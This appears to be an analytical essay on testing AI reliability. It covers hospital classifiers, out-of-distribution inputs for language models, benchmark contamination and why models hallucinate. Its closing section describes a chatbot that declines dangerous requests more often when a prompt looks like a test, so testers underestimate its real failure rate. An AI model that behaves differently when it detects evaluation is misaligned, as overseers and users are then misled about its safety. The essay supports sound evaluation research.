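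**Within the operating conditions.** If the maker sold the classifier for use in any hospital in a country, testers need cases from many hospitals, and adding patients from the same few hospitals is no substitute. If the classifier does well in all of ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail in as many as 26% of the country's hospitals, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would require it to do well in all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. Testers should also report the classifier's results for the hospital and the group of patients where it did worst.

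It would be unreasonable to require the usual accuracy from a system outside its operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests checking whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly under abnormal conditions, and notes that aircraft and nuclear plants often switch to a safe mode when uncertainty is too high. For the classifier, a suitable target would limit the share of wrong diagnoses that reach a doctor without a warning.

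Testers can't try everything outside the stated range, but they can search it for failures. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, trained a program to find conditions in which a model fails. For image classifiers, the program chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation, and earned a reward when the classifier gave a wrong answer. People then decided which failures mattered. In one of the paper's examples, the program finds that a driverless car's object detector fails in both snow and rain. Engineers preparing the car for a tropical city can ignore the snow and work on the rain. The report should still record the snow failure, because ignoring it is sound only while the car stays somewhere without snow.

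The stated operating conditions determine what counts as a pass. If the maker sold the classifier for every hospital, it has to diagnose patients correctly in the new hospital, but if it was sold only for hospitals like the first, it passes by declining to give a diagnosis. A classifier that confidently gives wrong diagnoses in the new hospital fails either way. The maker has to produce a better model if the classifier was sold for every hospital, but otherwise could add a reliable check on where the images come from.

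### Do users care about anything except whether the system works?

A doctor might object that the cause of a failure matters only to engineers, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whether it comes from a corrupted file or an unfamiliar scanner. On this view, an evaluation should report only how often the system is right in the doctor's own hospital.

That figure is the most useful one for deciding whether to rely on the system today, and a report should put it first. But nobody can tell from a low figure what to do about it. Suppose three hospitals each find that the classifier is right for only half of their patients. In the first, a faulty installation has damaged the parameter file. The second assigns patients to scanners in its own way, though the maker sold the classifier for any hospital. In the third, staff upload phone photographs of printed X-rays, which the instructions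 forbid. The first hospital needs a fresh copy, which wouldn't help the other two. The second needs a better model, and the third can upload the original files. To choose the right fix, each hospital needs to know which test the system failed.

A local score also goes out of date. If the second hospital had measured the classifier's accuracy before changing how it assigned patients to scanners, it might have found 95%. Staff who knew that the claim covered only certain ways of assigning patients would have had reason to test again after the change.

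The doctor could also object that makers choose the operating conditions and may choose them to make the model look good. Suppose the stated conditions exclude portable scanners, and 40% of a hospital's patients have their X-rays taken on one. The classifier is right for 95% of the patients within its conditions and 50% of the others, or 77% overall. A report that gave only the 95% would be accurate but of little use to this hospital. Alongside the accuracy within the operating conditions, testers can report what share of a typical customer's cases those conditions cover.

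## Does the distinction hold for general-purpose models with no stated operating conditions?

The hospital classifier had one training set, one objective and one job, so its makers could compare a new hospital with the old one and say whether they had meant the classifier for it. Large language models usually lack these reference points. Developers train them on vast and mostly undisclosed collections of text, in several stages with different objectives, and then offer them for almost any task a user can describe. An investigator has to say which environment the model was fitted to before calling a chatbot's failure a mismatch, and what the model was supposed to do before calling it a malfunction.

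### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

A language model usually goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then post-training, which includes fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses and often reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define "out of distribution" separately for each stage. One way to make their definition precise is to say that an input x is out of distribution for stage k if

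pₖ(x) < τₖ

where pₖ(x) is the probability of x under that stage's data and τₖ is a threshold that somebody chooses. The input is out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is so for any stage that matters to the task.

On this definition, a prompt can be familiar from pretraining but unfamiliar from fine-tuning. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may resemble pretraining text but none of the fine-tuning examples. If the model handles it badly, Wang and colleagues call this a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. Engineers might then add more varied instructions to the training data instead of more code.

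The definition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Nearly every long prompt has a tiny probability because nobody has written that exact text before. A useful threshold therefore has to rely on some measure of similarity. Outsiders often cannot estimate pₖ because they have no representative sample of the pretraining data. Even developers may struggle to trace a failure to one stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used models trained on chess games because ordinary pretraining collections are too "vast and uncontrolled" to show which stage produced a behaviour. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs "blurry" for models trained on so much of the web.

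Researchers have different ways of choosing unfamiliar inputs without inspecting all of a model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested a small model on stories with typing errors after training it from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain none. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, estimates how far a set of images overlaps with the training data of open models. It concludes, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is 5% or less for at least 90% of those models. That supports calling the images "out of distribution" for open models, but a closed model may have trained on different data.

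Another substitute is how rare something is in public sources. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in obscure languages. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are tagged Python, but only 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck and 11 are tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation and up to five attempts with error messages.

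Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. As Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and an experienced programmer would also find Brainfuck much harder than Python. A language that is rare but easy would be a better test. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Whether a failure outside the training distribution is a mismatch or a malfunction depends on what the maker promised. A company that advertises a chatbot for Python can call Brainfuck an unsuitable environment, but one that advertises it for "any programming language" cannot. General-purpose models are usually closer to the second case. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or limit the possible shifts when designing the system. A robustness claim must specify a domain, which the maker of such a system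 cannot do.

A customer can often set operating conditions when the maker has not. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot only to summarise discharge letters in English. The hospital can specify the kinds of letter, their length and the mistakes it will tolerate, and then test the model on a sample. The chatbot then has operating conditions for that job, though the maker may never have agreed to them.

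### Leaked test questions

A held-out test measures expected error only if the test questions played no part in building the model. That is hard to ensure when the training data include much of the web. Developers commonly search for training texts that share strings of words with a test question, but this search can miss reworded versions of the question.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test problem but would still teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces and for every one of the simpler programming problems in MBPP. The 76% figure is probably too low, because they searched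 all the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to at least 85% on both halves. It stayed near 28% on a related test, so the model seems to have learned the style of one test and little else. This is weak evidence, since random guessing would score about 24% on the related test. Reworded problems from MBPP, a programming test, also raised the score on a second programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. When the researchers added duplicates of MuSR problems at the rate they estimated for real training data, three models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the half that was not duplicated than without them.

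A leaked test can still predict performance for some users. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems that have a reworded copy in its training data and 60% of the rest. If 76% of the test problems have such copies, it scores 86.6%. The model would do equally well for a student whose textbook exercises are as common online as the test problems, but would solve only 60% of a researcher's problems if they were all new.

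Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that developers may no longer need models that cope outside the training distribution because they can bring all common tasks inside it. They accept that this may be a sensible aim, but they want developers to say openly that they are pursuing it, and they doubt that filling the gaps between known examples is always as good as coping with new ones. A buyer would also need to know which tasks are still rare in the training data, which a score on common tasks cannot show.

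Publication dates separate test material from training data more cleanly. *BioStudyBench* (2026) draws its tasks from biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model it tested. Its makers dropped 95 candidate papers because earlier drafts were public. Telling models to ignore what they learned after a certain date does not work, so the makers did not rely on such instructions. A recent date shows that a paper was not in the training data, but its findings may still resemble those of many older papers.

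Some researchers treat a drop in scores on later questions as a sign that earlier ones leaked into the training data. *Test of Time* (2025) found that this drop depends heavily on how the questions are written. When a language model wrote questions from papers that were certainly in the training data, scores did not drop for later papers.

### What small models trained from scratch can show

Researchers can control exactly how far a test is from the training data if they create all the data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained small models on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter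 to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in turn.

| Test task | Steps and answer exactly right |
|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100% |
| A new combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A familiar operation combined with a new one | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% |

On new combinations of familiar operations, the models wrote the correct steps but gave the wrong answer. In another experiment, models trained on operations in one order were tested on them in the reverse order. They wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning reproduces patterns from training and is a "brittle mirage" beyond those patterns.

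They also prove a limit on the error in use:

error in use ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible error on one case, and Δ measures the distance between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees that a model with low training error does well after a small enough shift, but it does not show that a large shift makes a model fail. If the error on each case is either 0 or 1, any error rate is consistent with the theorem once the distance reaches 0.5.

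The experiments don't settle how far the most capable models can reason beyond their training data. The small models were trained only on this puzzle, so they had little from which to learn that operations can combine freely. A model learned the new task quickly when about 0.015% of its fine-tuning examples showed it. The researchers also fine-tuned two ready-made models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which got 8.52% and 0.01% of the new combinations right. But the narrow fine-tuning may itself have taught those models to produce only the combinations in the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's hidden training data.

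Reinforcement learning can help even small models solve problems longer than any they trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that needed 11 to 14. The models improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included and which the pretrained model had almost never solved. A task can therefore be within a model's competence even if its training included no solved examples of that length. The models did not improve in this way when the reinforcement learning problems were too easy or too hard.

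The models also had to apply the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when at most 0.1% of the pretraining examples came from the new setting, but succeeded when 1% did. Both Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that a little exposure can make a large difference. Outsiders rarely know how much exposure a commercial model has had.

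### Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, which a model usually presents with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The paper's explanation starts with pretraining. A model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from false ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. One condition is that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements roughly match how often they occur.

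Birthdays are hard to classify because no pattern connects a person with a date. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many never appear at all. If 20% appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training data is true.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring discourages this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions reliably. The first declines the other 300 and scores 700. The second guesses on those 300, gets 60 right and scores 760. A developer who chooses by score would pick the second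 model, even though it also gave 240 wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, so declining is better.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. People who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. A proof by Xu and colleagues also implies that every language model will hallucinate on some input. In reply to such claims, Kalai and colleagues argue that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering only what it can from a stored list and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both results may be correct, because Xu and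 colleagues count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, which seems to include saying "I don't know".

### Is a confident falsehood a malfunction?

Many hallucinations are not out-of-distribution failures. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as only one of several causes, along with facts that follow no pattern, models poorly suited to a task, computations that are too hard and mistakes in the training texts. A model can hallucinate when asked an ordinary question, such as when someone's birthday is. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) also lists hallucination separately from unfamiliar inputs, as a failure internal to the model. But Vinay concludes that all the listed failures belong to the system and not to the model, so these categories do not show whether the model is defective.

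If training determines a model's function, a model that invents someone's birthday is often not malfunctioning. Pretraining rewarded plausible text, and later scoring rewarded guessing over leaving an answer blank. Like the water flea's response to predators, guessing is the best policy on average but sometimes wrong. Whether the model is malfunctioning is less clear if fine-tuning for accuracy gave some internal states the function of carrying information about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. In that case, a state that leads to a false birthday fails at its function. But if the date was never in the training data, the state had no information to carry, and the error doesn't require any part of the model to have broken.

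A general-purpose model may be mismatched with its environment even when the question is familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that for language models the scoring rule is part of the evaluation distribution. In a typical test, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", but it can be far worse for someone who asks how much of a medicine to give a child. A tendency to guess that suited the test then does harm in use, even if the prompt is identical, because the consequences of mistakes have changed.

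The function a model is deployed for sets a stricter standard. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, a false answer is a failure at that function, but it is a malfunction only if something is also wrong with the model itself. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model that has such a signal and guesses anyway is like the classifier that did not use the genuine sign in the new hospital's images, and its tendency to guess is then plausibly a defect. The case for a defect is weaker when the model cannot distinguish the falsehood from the truth.

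An invented date can also be a success, as when a novelist asks for a character's birthday. Since people use general-purpose models for both factual questions and fiction, nobody can classify an invented date as a failure without knowing what the user asked for.

Makers can't list every use, but they can offer something more definite than a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes". For example, they could set a confidence target by promising that the chatbot will answer factual questions only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Testers could then check whether at least 90% of its answers are correct, whatever the subject. A chatbot that fell well short of this would be malfunctioning by the maker's own standard. Testers would also have to report how often it declined to answer, because a chatbot that never answered would meet the target without being useful.

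### When a model can recognise the test

Language models can also sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes the tests less reliable. An exam question in a standard format looks different from a hurried user's message. If a model changes its behaviour in response to such differences, the test is a different environment from use. Suppose a chatbot declines dangerous requests 99% of the time when the prompt looks like a test and 90% of the time otherwise. Testers would report a 1% failure rate for these requests, when the rate in ordinary use is 10%.

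Prompts from real conversations, used with the users' permission, would reduce this gap. They would not remove it for long, because users adapt their prompts to the answers they get, and those answers can affect the data for the next round of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore compares robustness in such models to monitoring a changing system, where one certificate issued before release is not enough.
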